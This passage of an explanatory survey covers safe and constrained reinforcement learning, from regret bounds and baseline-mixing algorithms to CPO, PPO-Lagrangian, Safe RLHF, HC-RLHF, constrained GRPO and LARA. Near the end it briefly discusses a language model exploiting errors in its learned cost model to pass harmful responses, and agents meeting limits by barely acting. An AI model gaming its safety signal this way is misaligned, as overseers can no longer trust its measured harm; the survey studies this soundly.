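| Short cut through the yard | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Lane behind the warehouse | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Footpath | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Road | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The best policy overall always takes the short cut, and the best permitted policy always takes the lane. At the start, the robot knows only that the road's cost is at most 0.1. Suppose that over 10,000 deliveries it takes the footpath 500 times to learn the footpath's reward, the road 1,000 times because it can't yet rule out that the lane is over the limit, and the lane the other 8,500 times.

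| Reason for the loss | Loss per delivery | Deliveries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The limit rules out the short cut | 0.3 | 10,000 | 3,000 |
| The robot is learning which permitted route earns most | 0.2 | 500 | 100 |
| The robot is unsure whether the lane is permitted | 0.3 | 1,000 | 300 |

Regret against the best permitted policy is 400. This excludes the 3,000, which is by far the largest loss and doubles over the next 10,000 deliveries however well the robot learns. Only the 300 comes from having to be safe *while* learning, because a robot that could break the limit for a while would have tried the lane.

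Regret can also look low because the agent breaks the limit. In the simulations of *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026), two earlier methods start with no penalty on cost, so they exceed the limit and at first have lower regret than the new method. Their penalties then swing between too high and too low, and by the final episode their regret is 94 and 88, compared with 57 for the new method.

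### Mixing a safe baseline with a learned policy

Algorithms that allow no violation in sequential tasks start from a safe baseline, as the single-round methods do. In *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024) suggest that many applications have a "do-nothing" policy that breaks no constraint. For a self-driving car, the baseline could be a cautious rule-based controller with strict speed limits.

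Their algorithm, S-OPS, uses the baseline as follows:

1. Pick a candidate policy that earns a lot and would meet the limit under the *lowest* plausible costs. This test never excludes the best permitted policy.
2. Compute the candidate's worst plausible expected cost, $u$, from the highest plausible cost of each action and the highest plausible chance of reaching each state.
3. If $u$ is at most $\tau$, run the candidate. Otherwise, run the baseline with probability $p$ and the candidate with probability $1-p$, and follow the chosen policy to the end of the episode.
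4. Update the estimates and return to step 1.

If $b$ is an upper bound on the baseline's expected cost, the expected cost of the mixture is at most $pb+(1-p)u$. Setting this equal to the limit gives

$$p=\frac{u-\tau}{u-b}.$$

With $\tau=0.2$, $b=0.1$ and $u=0.5$, the agent runs the baseline with probability $0.3/0.4=0.75$. The expected cost is then at most $0.75\times0.1+0.25\times0.5=0.2$.

If the robot's candidate is the lane and its baseline is the road, caution costs less and less as the data accumulate:

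| Worst plausible cost of the lane | Probability of taking the road | True expected cost | Reward lost to caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 89% | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| 0.50 | 75% | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| 0.30 | 50% | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.25 | 33% | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 0.21 | 9% | 0.19 | 0.03 |

The top row applies to the first delivery, when all that is known is that no delivery can cost more than 1. Even then, the robot has an 11% chance of trying something new. The lane's true cost is exactly at the limit of 0.2, so its worst plausible cost never quite falls to that limit, and the robot keeps taking the road sometimes.

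The guarantee covers expected cost, averaged over the random choice between the two policies. If the lane really cost 0.5, a quarter of all deliveries would use a policy well over the limit, and this would still not count as a violation. A single delivery can also cost more than its policy's expected cost. If a near miss with a pedestrian costs 1 and an uneventful delivery costs 0, a limit of 0.2 allows a near miss in one delivery out of five on average.

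If an episode is a day of 100 deliveries, the robot chooses between the two policies at random once, in the morning, and may spend the whole day following one that exceeds the limit. Choosing again before each delivery would spread the risk more evenly. But when actions change later situations, switching partway can do worse than following either policy all day.

A limit on an episode's total cost also lets a low-cost step offset a high-cost one. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) prevents this by limiting the mean cost at every step, but its method allows some violations during exploration. For agents that balance several goals, *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) allows none, whether the limits apply to totals or to single steps, though they still apply to expected cost.

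### Less pessimism from the same baseline

*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the first bounds of this kind for unknown transition probabilities. Its algorithm, OptPess-LP, adds a penalty to every cost estimate, with larger penalties for actions it has rarely tried. It runs the baseline until the baseline's penalised cost is comfortably below the limit. After that, it solves a linear programme to find the most promising policy whose penalised cost is within the limit. Every policy it runs satisfies the constraint on its own, not just on average over a random choice of policies.

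The size of the penalty determines how much reward the agent loses. If the penalty is too large, the agent rejects safe policies that earn more. If it is too small, a policy can pass the test and still break the limit, because the agent may have misjudged where its actions lead.

Later work mostly made the algorithms less pessimistic. The table shows the part of each regret bound that grows with the number of episodes $T$, where $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions, $H$ the number of steps and $d$ the initial margin, $\tau-b$. The last column gives the number of episodes after which that part is smaller than the largest possible loss, for 20 states, five actions, five steps and a margin of 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms.

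| Algorithm | Regret | Episodes before the bound is informative |
|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP, 2021 | $H^3S^{1.5}\sqrt{AT}/d$ | 2.5 billion |
| DOPE, 2021 | $H^3S\sqrt{AT}/d$ | 125 million |
| DOPE+, 2024 | $H^{2.5}S\sqrt{AT}/d$ | 25 million |

These figures are optimistic because they leave out terms in the full bounds that don't grow with $T$ but can be huge. For DOPE+ in this example, one such term is about 12 billion.

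Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021) implemented OptPess-LP and found that it stayed on the baseline for long stretches because its pessimism discouraged exploration. Their algorithm, DOPE, keeps the pessimism about cost but plans with the most favourable transition probabilities that fit the data. The cost penalty is large enough to cover any error this introduces. More policies therefore pass the test, and the agent leaves the baseline sooner.

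One of their simulations streams media to a device over a fast or a slow connection. The agent tries to keep the device's buffer from running empty, but it may use the fast connection in at most five of the ten steps on average. The baseline was the best policy under a limit of one step. DOPE and OptPess-LP never broke the five-step limit. DOPE's regret soon slowed to the $\sqrt T$ rate, while OptPess-LP's was still growing linearly. An optimistic method with no pessimism about cost had the lowest regret but often broke the limit. Less cautious baselines reduced DOPE's regret slightly.

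DOPE+, from *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024), shrinks the penalty further. DOPE allows for an error at any step changing the remaining cost by as much as $H$. But an episode's total cost can't exceed $H$, so it can't vary by that much at every step. DOPE+ takes this into account, which replaces a factor of $2H$ in the penalty with $8\sqrt H$, plus some smaller terms. The new factor is smaller only for episodes of more than 16 steps.

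All three algorithms keep separate estimates for every state. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm for problems where rewards, costs and transitions are linear in known features. It achieves regret of order $\sqrt T$ with no violation in any episode, and neither its regret bound nor its computing time depends on the number of states.

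### Why slack allows exploration

S-OPS works even if the rewards change arbitrarily from one episode to the next, as long as the costs come from fixed distributions. Its original bound was of order $\sqrt T/d^2$ for margins below 1. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, show that the same algorithm achieves $\sqrt T/d$. Rearranging the mixing rule gives

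$$p=\frac{(1-p)\,(u-\tau)}{d}.$$

The numerator is the candidate's possible excess over the limit, multiplied by the probability of running the candidate. Each run of the candidate gives the agent more information about it, so the possible excess shrinks and the numerators add up to only about $\sqrt T$. Dividing this sum by $d$ gives the expected number of episodes in which the agent runs the baseline.

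Under this rule, the baseline's slack has to offset the candidate's possible excess, so the agent can run the candidate more often when the baseline is further below the limit. If the candidate might exceed the limit by 0.3, the agent can run it in 3% of episodes with a slack of 0.01, in 25% with a slack of 0.1, and in 63% with a slack of 0.5. More slack therefore gives the agent more data per episode about policies that might turn out to be permitted.

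The initial margin $d$ may be much smaller than the Slater margin $\rho$, because some other policy has far more slack than the known baseline. The initial margin can also be small merely because nobody has measured the baseline's cost precisely, since $b$ is only an upper bound. Zuo and Stradi's new algorithm, MA-OPS, therefore looks for a better baseline before it pays any attention to reward:

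1. Find the policy that would be furthest below the limit under the lowest plausible costs. Its apparent margin is an upper estimate of $\rho$.
2. Compute the margin that this policy has even under the highest plausible costs.
3. If the original baseline's margin is at least half the upper estimate, keep that baseline and stop. If the new policy's guaranteed margin is at least half the upper estimate, adopt the new policy as the baseline and stop.
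4. Otherwise, mix the new policy with the original baseline by the same rule as before, collect more data and return to step 1.

The search ends after about $1/(d\rho)$ episodes, all within the limit, with a baseline whose margin is at least $\rho/2$. The agent then runs S-OPS from there. Its total regret is of order

$$\frac{\sqrt T}{\rho}+\frac{1}{d\rho}.$$

With 10,000 episodes, $d=0.1$ and $\rho=0.5$, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is $200+20=220$, while the older bound of $\sqrt T/d$ is 1,000. If $d$ is 0.01, the new bound rises to 400 and the older one to 10,000, which guarantees nothing if an episode can lose at most 1.

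The factors left out are large. With five steps, five actions and 20 states at each step, the second term alone is about 2.5 billion at $d=0.1$. Zuo and Stradi report no experiments. The search also does not account for the new baseline's reward. The proof assumes that every baseline episode loses as much reward as possible, so the bound is the same whether the baseline earns nothing or nearly as much as the best permitted policy. A robot that switches to a much safer but much slower road would learn faster, but could lose more reward while learning.

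### What no safe algorithm can avoid

Zuo and Stradi also prove that the bound's dependence on $T$, $d$ and $\rho$ can't be improved, except by logarithmic factors. For every algorithm that stays within the limit in all episodes with high probability, there is a problem on which its regret is of order $\sqrt T/\rho+1/(d\rho)$. The proof covers Slater margins up to 1/8, so it doesn't apply to the example with $\rho=0.5$. The proof uses two situations.

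In one example, an attractive action has a mean cost that is either exactly at the limit or about $1/\sqrt T$ above it. With $T = 10{,}000$ episodes, the difference is 0.01, which is barely detectable even from 10,000 noisy measurements. To stay within the limit in the higher-cost case when $\rho=0.1$, the agent must choose something safer in about 9% of episodes. It must do the same when the action is permitted, so it loses reward unnecessarily in about 900 episodes.

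In the other, the agent has two attractive actions. One stays $\rho$ below the limit and the other exceeds it by more than $\rho$, but the agent doesn't know which is which. A policy that is safe either way can give the two actions a combined probability of only about $d/\rho$. Telling them apart takes about $1/\rho^2$ observations, so the agent needs about $1/(d\rho)$ episodes. With $d=0.01$ and $\rho=0.1$, it can try these actions in about one episode in ten and needs about 100 observations, so it mostly plays the baseline for roughly 1,000 episodes.

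### Without a known safe policy

The baseline requirement is that the agent know a safe policy and a bound on its cost. An agent that knows only the policy can safely run it repeatedly to measure the cost. Liu and colleagues show how to do this without any violation, as do Li and colleagues.

If a safe policy exists but the agent doesn't know one, the agent can keep total violation below a constant that doesn't grow with $T$. Liu and colleagues do this with a multiplier method that aims below the limit in episode $t$ by a margin that shrinks like $1/\sqrt t$. But they bound only signed violation, so episodes below the limit can offset episodes above it.

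Stradi and colleagues give a constant bound on positive violation. Their algorithm, CV-OPS, first runs two learners against each other. One chooses policies to reduce violation, and the other puts weight on whichever constraint the first is breaking most. Once the average result is clearly below every limit, the agent switches to S-OPS, with a random mixture of all its earlier policies as the baseline. With high probability, all violations occur before the switch.

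That phase can be long. The bound on violation grows like $1/\rho^4$, which is 16 for $\rho=0.5$ and 10,000 for $\rho=0.1$, not counting constants that are also raised to the fourth power. Such a guarantee suits a robot that can spend its early episodes in an empty yard, but it does little to protect people if the robot has to learn around them.

### When no policy has slack

Suppose the limit were 0.1 and no route cost less than the road. The baseline would then be exactly on the limit, and the mixing rule would give $p=1$ for any candidate that might exceed it. The robot could never try another route, so it would never learn whether one was permitted. If the footpath also cost 0.1, the robot would lose 0.1 on every delivery. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (2024) proves more generally that if an agent can't verify that anything outside its initial safe set is safe, and something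 better lies outside, its regret grows in proportion to $T$.

The agent then has to accept some violations. SV-OPS, also by Stradi and colleagues, runs the candidate policy from S-OPS without mixing in a baseline. Regret and positive violation are both of order $\sqrt T$, and neither bound depends on $\rho$. Over 10,000 episodes that is about 100 of each, ignoring other factors. If $\rho$ is only 0.01, keeping violation well below $\sqrt T$ can raise regret to order $\sqrt T/\rho$, or 10,000. A designer with so little slack may have to choose between allowing some violations and using an agent that hardly learns.

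*Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues, 2025) achieves the same two rates with an algorithm that also handles arbitrarily changing costs, without being told which case applies. When costs change arbitrarily, signed violation still grows no faster than about $\sqrt T$, even if no policy has slack. But the reward guarantee in this case is only a fraction $\rho/(1+\rho)$ of what the best unconstrained policy earns, and that fraction is zero when $\rho$ is zero.

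## Constrained training of neural networks and language models

To stay within a limit while it learns, an agent must account for how wrong its cost estimates could be. The methods described so far calculate this from how often the agent has tried each action, or from a matrix of the features it has seen. A robot that steers by camera needs a neural network, and two networks can fit the same data equally well yet make different predictions for a corner of the yard missing from that data. Bounds on a network's error exist, but they can be too loose to be useful, like the safety margin of Deb and colleagues.

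Most of the theorems no longer apply without a usable worst case. Practical methods measure the average cost of recent episodes and try to bring it to the limit.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

A robot can measure the cost of its current policy by running it. But every update produces a new policy, which visits different states and may cost more. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, reduce this risk by keeping each new policy close to the last, so that recent data still predict its cost fairly well. Each update of their algorithm, CPO, works as follows:

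1. Run the current policy and estimate its cost. Estimate how reward and cost would change with each of the network's weights.
2. Among small steps, find the one that promises the most reward while keeping predicted cost at or below $\tau$. A step counts as small if the average divergence between the old and new action probabilities is at most $D$.
3. If no small step would meet the limit, ignore reward and take the step that lowers cost fastest.
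4. Check the proposed step against the sampled data, and shorten it until it passes.

If the agent could solve step 2 exactly, the new policy's expected discounted cost would be at most

$$\tau+\frac{\sqrt{2D}\;\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. To find $\epsilon$, let the new policy choose one action and the old policy all later ones, and take the largest resulting change in expected cost from any state. This theorem does cover neural networks, but the allowance is huge. With $\gamma=0.99$, $D=0.01$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, it is about 140. If each step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost can't exceed 100 anyway.

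The implemented version of CPO also replaces the exact problem with linear approximations and sampled averages. A recent successor, *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), describes CPO as bounding the worst-case violation at each update, but only the idealised version does this. Achiam and colleagues derive a stricter update that would keep every policy within the limit if the first one was, but its steps are too small to be practical.

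The CPO experiments used simulated robots that earned reward for running in a wide circle while staying inside a smaller area, or for collecting apples while avoiding bombs. In the simplest tasks, CPO's cost settled almost exactly at the limit. A comparison method with an adjustable multiplier usually ended within the limit but exceeded it during training. In one task, a four-legged robot behaved acceptably until it learned to run, when its cost rose sharply because the multiplier couldn't increase fast enough. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 prevented violations in the simplest tasks but could greatly reduce the reward. Fixed penalties did worse. With a penalty of 1, the four-legged robot incurred very high costs, and with a penalty of 5, it never learned to earn any reward.

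CPO can also add the predicted chance of soon entering an unsafe state to the cost, to allow for its approximations. Most of the published learning curves show this combined cost, not the actual cost. Adding the prediction did bring the actual cost closer to the limit.

### Safety Gym and the adjustable price

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard framework for safe exploration. Its benchmark, Safety Gym, had 18 simulated environments, according to Packt Hub. In its announcement, *Safety Gym* (2019), OpenAI presented it as a standard way to compare how well algorithms avoid serious mistakes while learning.

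The benchmark also helped to popularise PPO-Lagrangian, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. This method adds a multiplier to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common way to train neural policies:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and record the average cost.
2. Raise the multiplier $y$ if the average is above the limit, and lower it otherwise.
3. For each action taken, estimate its reward advantage $A_r$ and cost advantage $A_c$, which are the extra reward and extra cost it leads to compared with the policy's usual behaviour. Two further networks supply the estimates.
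4. Make actions with a high $A_r-yA_c$ more likely and the others less likely, but limit how far one update can move the policy.

The method needs only small changes to ordinary training code, but the multiplier adjusts late. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe the resulting cycle in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*. The policy becomes unsafe before the multiplier has risen enough to stop it, then the multiplier overshoots and makes the policy too cautious, and the cycle repeats.

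Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, borrow a remedy from control engineering. The ordinary multiplier responds only to the accumulated excess, so they add a term for the current excess and another for how quickly the cost is changing. If the limit is 25 and the average cost rises from 5 to 15 to 24 over three batches, the ordinary multiplier stays at zero because no batch has exceeded the limit. The new terms can raise the penalty before the fourth batch exceeds the limit.

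Their method set a new state of the art on Safety Gym, but it has more settings to tune. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a successor to the benchmark, warns that setting any of the three terms too high harms training. Zhang and colleagues, citing an earlier empirical study, write that the method often does no better in practice than the ordinary update. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes a more elaborate controller that includes both updates as special cases. The paper reports less oscillation, so far only in simulation.

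Even the basic multiplier is sensitive to its learning rate, which visibly changed the learning curves in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022). The right size for the multiplier also varies between tasks. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested eight fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000. The largest that preserved more than 75% of the reward earned without a penalty was 1 in a simple navigation task, 10 for a simulated car and 30 for a simulated ant. The same paper used these tests to set the step size and upper bound of its adaptive multiplier, so the adaptive version still needed tuning.

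### How often trained agents exceed the limit

In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) used PPO-Lagrangian to train simulated cars with a limit of 25 on the average cost per episode. They then counted the test episodes with a cost above 25 and those with a cost above 100.

| Task | Over 25 | Over 100 | Average cost must be at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, easy | 18.0% | 14.0% | 15.0 |
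| Driving, medium | 32.8% | 26.0% | 27.7 |
| Driving, hard | 39.2% | 31.6% | 33.5 |
| Reaching a goal among obstacles | 20.8% | 13.2% | 15.1 |

The last column follows from the other two because costs can't be negative. On the hard task, for example, the episodes over 100 alone contribute at least 31.6 to the average. The agents therefore exceeded even their average limit on the medium and hard tasks. The extra cost didn't bring high returns either, with averages of −794 and −653 on those tasks. Part of the excess may come from testing the policies without the random variation in actions they had during training.

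When these agents broke the limit, they usually exceeded it by a wide margin. In the driving tasks, about four in five of the episodes that exceeded the limit of 25 also exceeded 100.

Zhang and colleagues train a second network to set a separate multiplier for each state, so that the limit holds in every state. On its own, this makes the oscillation worse, because a change meant for one state also affects similar ones. They counter the oscillation with a squared penalty, much as Müller and colleagues did in small problems, and prove that the multipliers converge under standard assumptions. Any policy that training converges to is then safe in every state, but the result doesn't limit violations before convergence.

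### Safe RLHF

A language model is also a policy, with the prompt as its state and the response as its action. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is trained to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. A single preference has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, which conflict when someone asks how to do something dangerous.

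*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separates helpfulness from harmlessness. Workers marked a response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, then ranked responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They agreed 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when asked for a single overall preference.

The helpfulness rankings train a reward model $R$, and the harm rankings and safety labels train a cost model $C$. A cost of 0 marks the border between safe and harmful. The estimated probability that a response with cost $C$ is more harmful than a borderline one is $1/(1+e^{-C})$. This is 95% for a cost of 3 and 5% for a cost of −3.

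Ideally, no response to any prompt would have a cost above 0. Reinforcement learning can't easily ensure that, so Dai and colleagues limit the average instead:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big]\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big]+m\le0,$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ here is a response, and $m$ is a constant that makes the limit stricter or looser. A multiplier enforces the limit, as in PPO-Lagrangian. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a version for models that also take images, adjusts the logarithm of the multiplier, so the multiplier itself can never become negative.

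Three rounds of training cut the share of harmful responses from Alpaca-7B, a small open model, from 53.08% to 2.45%, as judged by human workers, and human ratings of helpfulness also rose. Seven fixed penalties between 0.01 and 100 were tested for comparison. The extreme ones sacrificed either helpfulness or safety, and even the moderate ones did worse than the adjustable multiplier, with GPT-4 as the judge. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) nevertheless returns to a fixed penalty.

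### Harm concentrated in one group of prompts

Suppose a tenth of the prompts are about combining medicines, and the cost model's scores are accurate.

| Prompts | Share | Average cost | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 90% | −3 | −2.7 |
| Combining medicines | 10% | +8 | +0.8 |
| All prompts | 100% | −1.9 | −1.9 |

The language model is well within a limit of 0, although almost all its answers about medicines are harmful, because its cautious answers to everyday questions offset them. Cautious rounds offset bad ones in the same way in a signed violation.

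Counting harmful responses prevents safe responses from cancelling out harmful ones, but the overall rate can still hide a high rate of harm on one topic. If 10% of prompts were about medicines, and 20% of the answers to those and 0.5% of all other answers were harmful, the overall rate would be 2.45%, the same as in the Safe RLHF experiment. A separate limit for medical prompts would fix this case, but someone has to know beforehand which groups of prompts need one.

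### Testing a candidate before accepting it

Safe RLHF adjusts the multiplier from noisy averages and never checks whether the finished model meets the limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds such a check in a method called HC-RLHF:

1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Train a candidate model on the first part.
3. Use the second part to compute an upper bound on the candidate's expected cost that holds with probability at least $1-\delta$.
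4. Return the candidate if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found".

The second part has to stay out of training because the candidate will look better than it is on data used to produce it. The bound depends on how much data is left for the test. Suppose 2% of 2,000 held-out responses are harmful. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, then puts the true rate at no more than 4.7% with 95% confidence, so the model would pass a limit of 5% but not one of 4%. If 2% of only 200 held-out responses were harmful, the bound would be 10.7%.

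*On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) introduced this family of methods, including the option to return no model. Sometimes there isn't enough data to show that any model is safe, and an algorithm that always had to return one would violate its safety guarantee. But an algorithm that never returns a model would also satisfy the definition, so the guarantee doesn't ensure that an algorithm is useful. When no model is returned, the developer can keep using an existing one, but it may exceed the limit.

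The guarantee also covers only one test. A developer who keeps adjusting the model and retesting it on the same data will eventually get a passing result by chance.

### Constrained GRPO

Many developers now train language models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt, the model generates a group of responses, and training favours those that score above the group's average. GRPO calculates each response's advantage as its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, so it needs no separate network to estimate advantages.

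*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, February 2026) found that this scaling interferes with multipliers. The obvious approach, subtracting the weighted costs from the reward and then scaling the result, makes a signal's influence depend on its spread within the group as well as its weight. Suppose the rewards of 16 responses have a standard deviation of 0.1, and half the responses break a rule, which gives the costs a standard deviation of 0.5. With equal weights, the rule has five times as much influence as the reward. If only one response breaks the rule, the ratio falls to about 2.4 with the same weights.

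Constrained GRPO scales the reward and each cost separately before combining them. This makes the multipliers easier to control, but the update no longer follows the original objective exactly. For example, the scaled costs have the same spread whether one or eight of 16 responses break the rule.

In a small grid world with a 1% limit on each of two kinds of violation, combining the signals before scaling them pushed violations almost to zero, even with small multipliers. Scaling them separately let the agent use the 1% allowances. On a driving benchmark, combining the signals first instead left compliance with the rule about staying on the road well below its target, even though that rule had nearly the largest possible weight. The table shows results on real scenes, where the target was 99% for each of the three rules.

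| Training | No at-fault collision | Stays on drivable area | Right direction | Progress score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 95.3% | 78.9% | 97.8% | 0.836 |
| GRPO, equal fixed weights, scaled separately | 90.8% | 66.1% | 90.0% | 0.954 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 98.6% | 89.1% | 99.4% | 0.721 |
| Constrained GRPO, scaled separately | 95.7% | 92.8% | 98.9% | 0.796 |

Constrained GRPO had the best overall driving score on these scenes but missed all three targets, while PPO-Lagrangian met one. In a second stage with synthetic scenes, which tested whether the car could recover from mistakes, Constrained GRPO's compliance fell to between 83% and 90%. These rates are averages over scenes, so even a 99% target would have allowed a collision in one scene out of a hundred.

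The method did well on school mathematics problems, where the reward favoured short answers and correctness was one of the constraints. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with it answered 88.7% of the problems correctly, compared with 76.8% for a GRPO variant without constraints. PPO-Lagrangian reached 89.1%, but its answers were longer.

### Setting the multiplier at the time of use

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, July 2026) presents LARA, a method that does not change the language model's weights. LARA chooses a multiplier $y$ and scores possible responses by $r-yc$, where $r$ and $c$ are the outputs of a reward model and a cost model. To choose $y$, it samples several responses to each of a small set of prompts and searches for the value at which expected cost just meets the limit.

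A fixed penalty couldn't produce the one-in-ten policy on the family account, but here it can, because LARA's ideal policy also has to stay close to the original model. It gives each response a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}\;e^{(r-yc)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the response's original probability and a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the original. Suppose the original model proposes the thriller and the cartoon equally often and $\beta=0.1$. With $y=0.52$, the thriller's probability is about 10%. Small changes in $y$ now cause small changes in behaviour.

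The main version of LARA generates $N$ responses and returns the one with the highest score. Chittepu and colleagues treat the calibrated multiplier as exact for this procedure, but returning the highest-scoring response is different from sampling at random from the ideal policy. At $y=0.52$ the thriller scores 0.38 and the cartoon 0.6, so LARA returns the thriller only if all $N$ responses are thrillers. That happens 6% of the time with four responses and practically never with 16.

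The procedure worked better in tests than this example might suggest. On Llama-3.2-3B, the calibrated multiplier of 0.6 met the limit, while smaller values violated it and larger ones reduced helpfulness unnecessarily. Safe RLHF balanced helpfulness and harm better, but it requires retraining the model.

### Which guarantees remain

| Method | What is proved | What the proof leaves out |
|---|---|---|
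| CPO | A bound on expected cost after an exactly solved update | The approximate update that runs |
| PPO-Lagrangian and Safe RLHF | No bound on the cost of the networks they train | – |
| HC-RLHF | With probability at least $1-\delta$, the tested model's expected cost is within the limit | Errors in the cost model, and prompts unlike the test prompts |
| Constrained GRPO | How an update responds to a change in a multiplier | Any bound on cost |
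| LARA | With probability at least $1-\delta$, the multiplier is close to its ideal value | The cost of the response with the highest score |

HC-RLHF is the only one of these methods with a useful guarantee about the cost of the model a developer would deploy. The bound in LARA's theorem is also very loose. If rewards and costs lie between −1 and 1, $\beta$ is 1 and the search covers multipliers up to 2, getting one of the error terms below 0.1 takes about 670 billion responses per prompt.

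### When the cost is only an estimate

Even HC-RLHF's guarantee applies to the cost model's scores rather than to actual harm. Training selects for responses with high reward and low estimated cost, and these can include harmful responses that the cost model wrongly scores as safe.

In the third round of Safe RLHF, the cost model classified about 86% of test responses correctly. If half of a model's responses are harmful and the cost model misclassifies 14% of each kind, it passes 43 harmless responses and 7 harmful ones out of every 100. The 7 harmful ones may well be more helpful, because they answer dangerous questions instead of refusing. If training makes them five times as common relative to the harmless ones, 45% of the responses that pass are harmful, and the average estimated cost may not have changed.

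The published evidence for this is mostly indirect. When Chittepu and colleagues scored LARA's responses with separate reward and cost models, raising the multiplier clearly reduced harm, but it made almost no difference when GPT-4o-mini was the judge. They argue that this is because the GPT judge tends to give a response similar scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, with a correlation of 0.73, against 0.13 for the learned models. That is plausible, but the separate cost model came from the Safe RLHF project, whose harm labels closely resemble those used to train LARA's own cost model. The two models could therefore share mistakes that an outside judge doesn't make.

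A learned signal may also fail to measure the danger. Tetteh and Fleming added scores from CLIP, a model that rates how well an image matches a description, such as a car about to hit a barrier. In their racing-track analysis, the scores didn't rise in the 40 steps before a collision. The version with CLIP still reduced the share of very costly episodes on the hard driving task from 31.6% to 19.4%, but 28.6% of its episodes had no cost and very little reward, compared with 5.2% without CLIP. Some of these cars may have avoided collisions by hardly driving. On the easy task, the share of very costly episodes more than doubled with CLIP.

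*SafeDojo* (2026) trains robot arms inside a learned video simulator, where another network predicts the probability of hitting an obstacle. The average of the 16 highest predictions in each attempt is subject to a limit of 0.2. Training in the simulator avoids many collisions on the real robot, and the share of tasks completed without a collision rose by 8.25 percentage points over the best alternative. But the constraint depends on the estimates of both the simulator and the predictor. If the simulator shows the arm clearing a cup that it would really knock over, that collision doesn't count towards the limit.

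One response is to keep collecting data. From the second round of Safe RLHF onwards, researchers attacked the latest model to find prompts that still produced harmful answers, and workers labelled its new responses to train the next cost model. The cost model's accuracy fell from 95.6% in the first round to 84.5% in the second, which suggests the new cases were harder. Human workers still found far less harm at the end, so if the language model was exploiting the cost model's errors, it wasn't doing so on a large scale.

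Another response is pessimism, as in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which trains a policy against the worst objective within a set distance of the estimated one. This helps only if the true objective lies within that distance, and a larger distance makes the policy more cautious. The paper proves that training approaches a point where small changes no longer help, but this result does not bound harm. Chittepu and colleagues suggest resampling LARA's calibration prompts and choosing one of the higher multipliers that result. This protects against an unlucky sample of prompts but not against a systematic error in the cost model.

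Having people score the held-out responses in HC-RLHF's test would be a more direct check, because the bound would then apply to harm as people judge it. But human labels are expensive, and the earlier example needed 2,000 of them to show that a model with a measured rate of 2% was below 5%. For harms that depend on a sequence of tool calls, a developer can use a temporal-logic filter instead of learned costs.

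### Use in deployed models

No public evidence shows that leading AI laboratories train their deployed models with explicit limits on expected harm. Girgis and colleagues describe fixed, hand-set weights as common practice when developers fine-tune large models. They add that even methods with several goals, such as Anthropic's Constitutional AI, typically reduce them to a single score before training. Dai and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic have reported using prompts from adversarial testing in RLHF, but this affects the choice of training data and sets no limit on expected harm. Laboratories publish few details of how they train their latest models, so some may use such limits without disclosing them.
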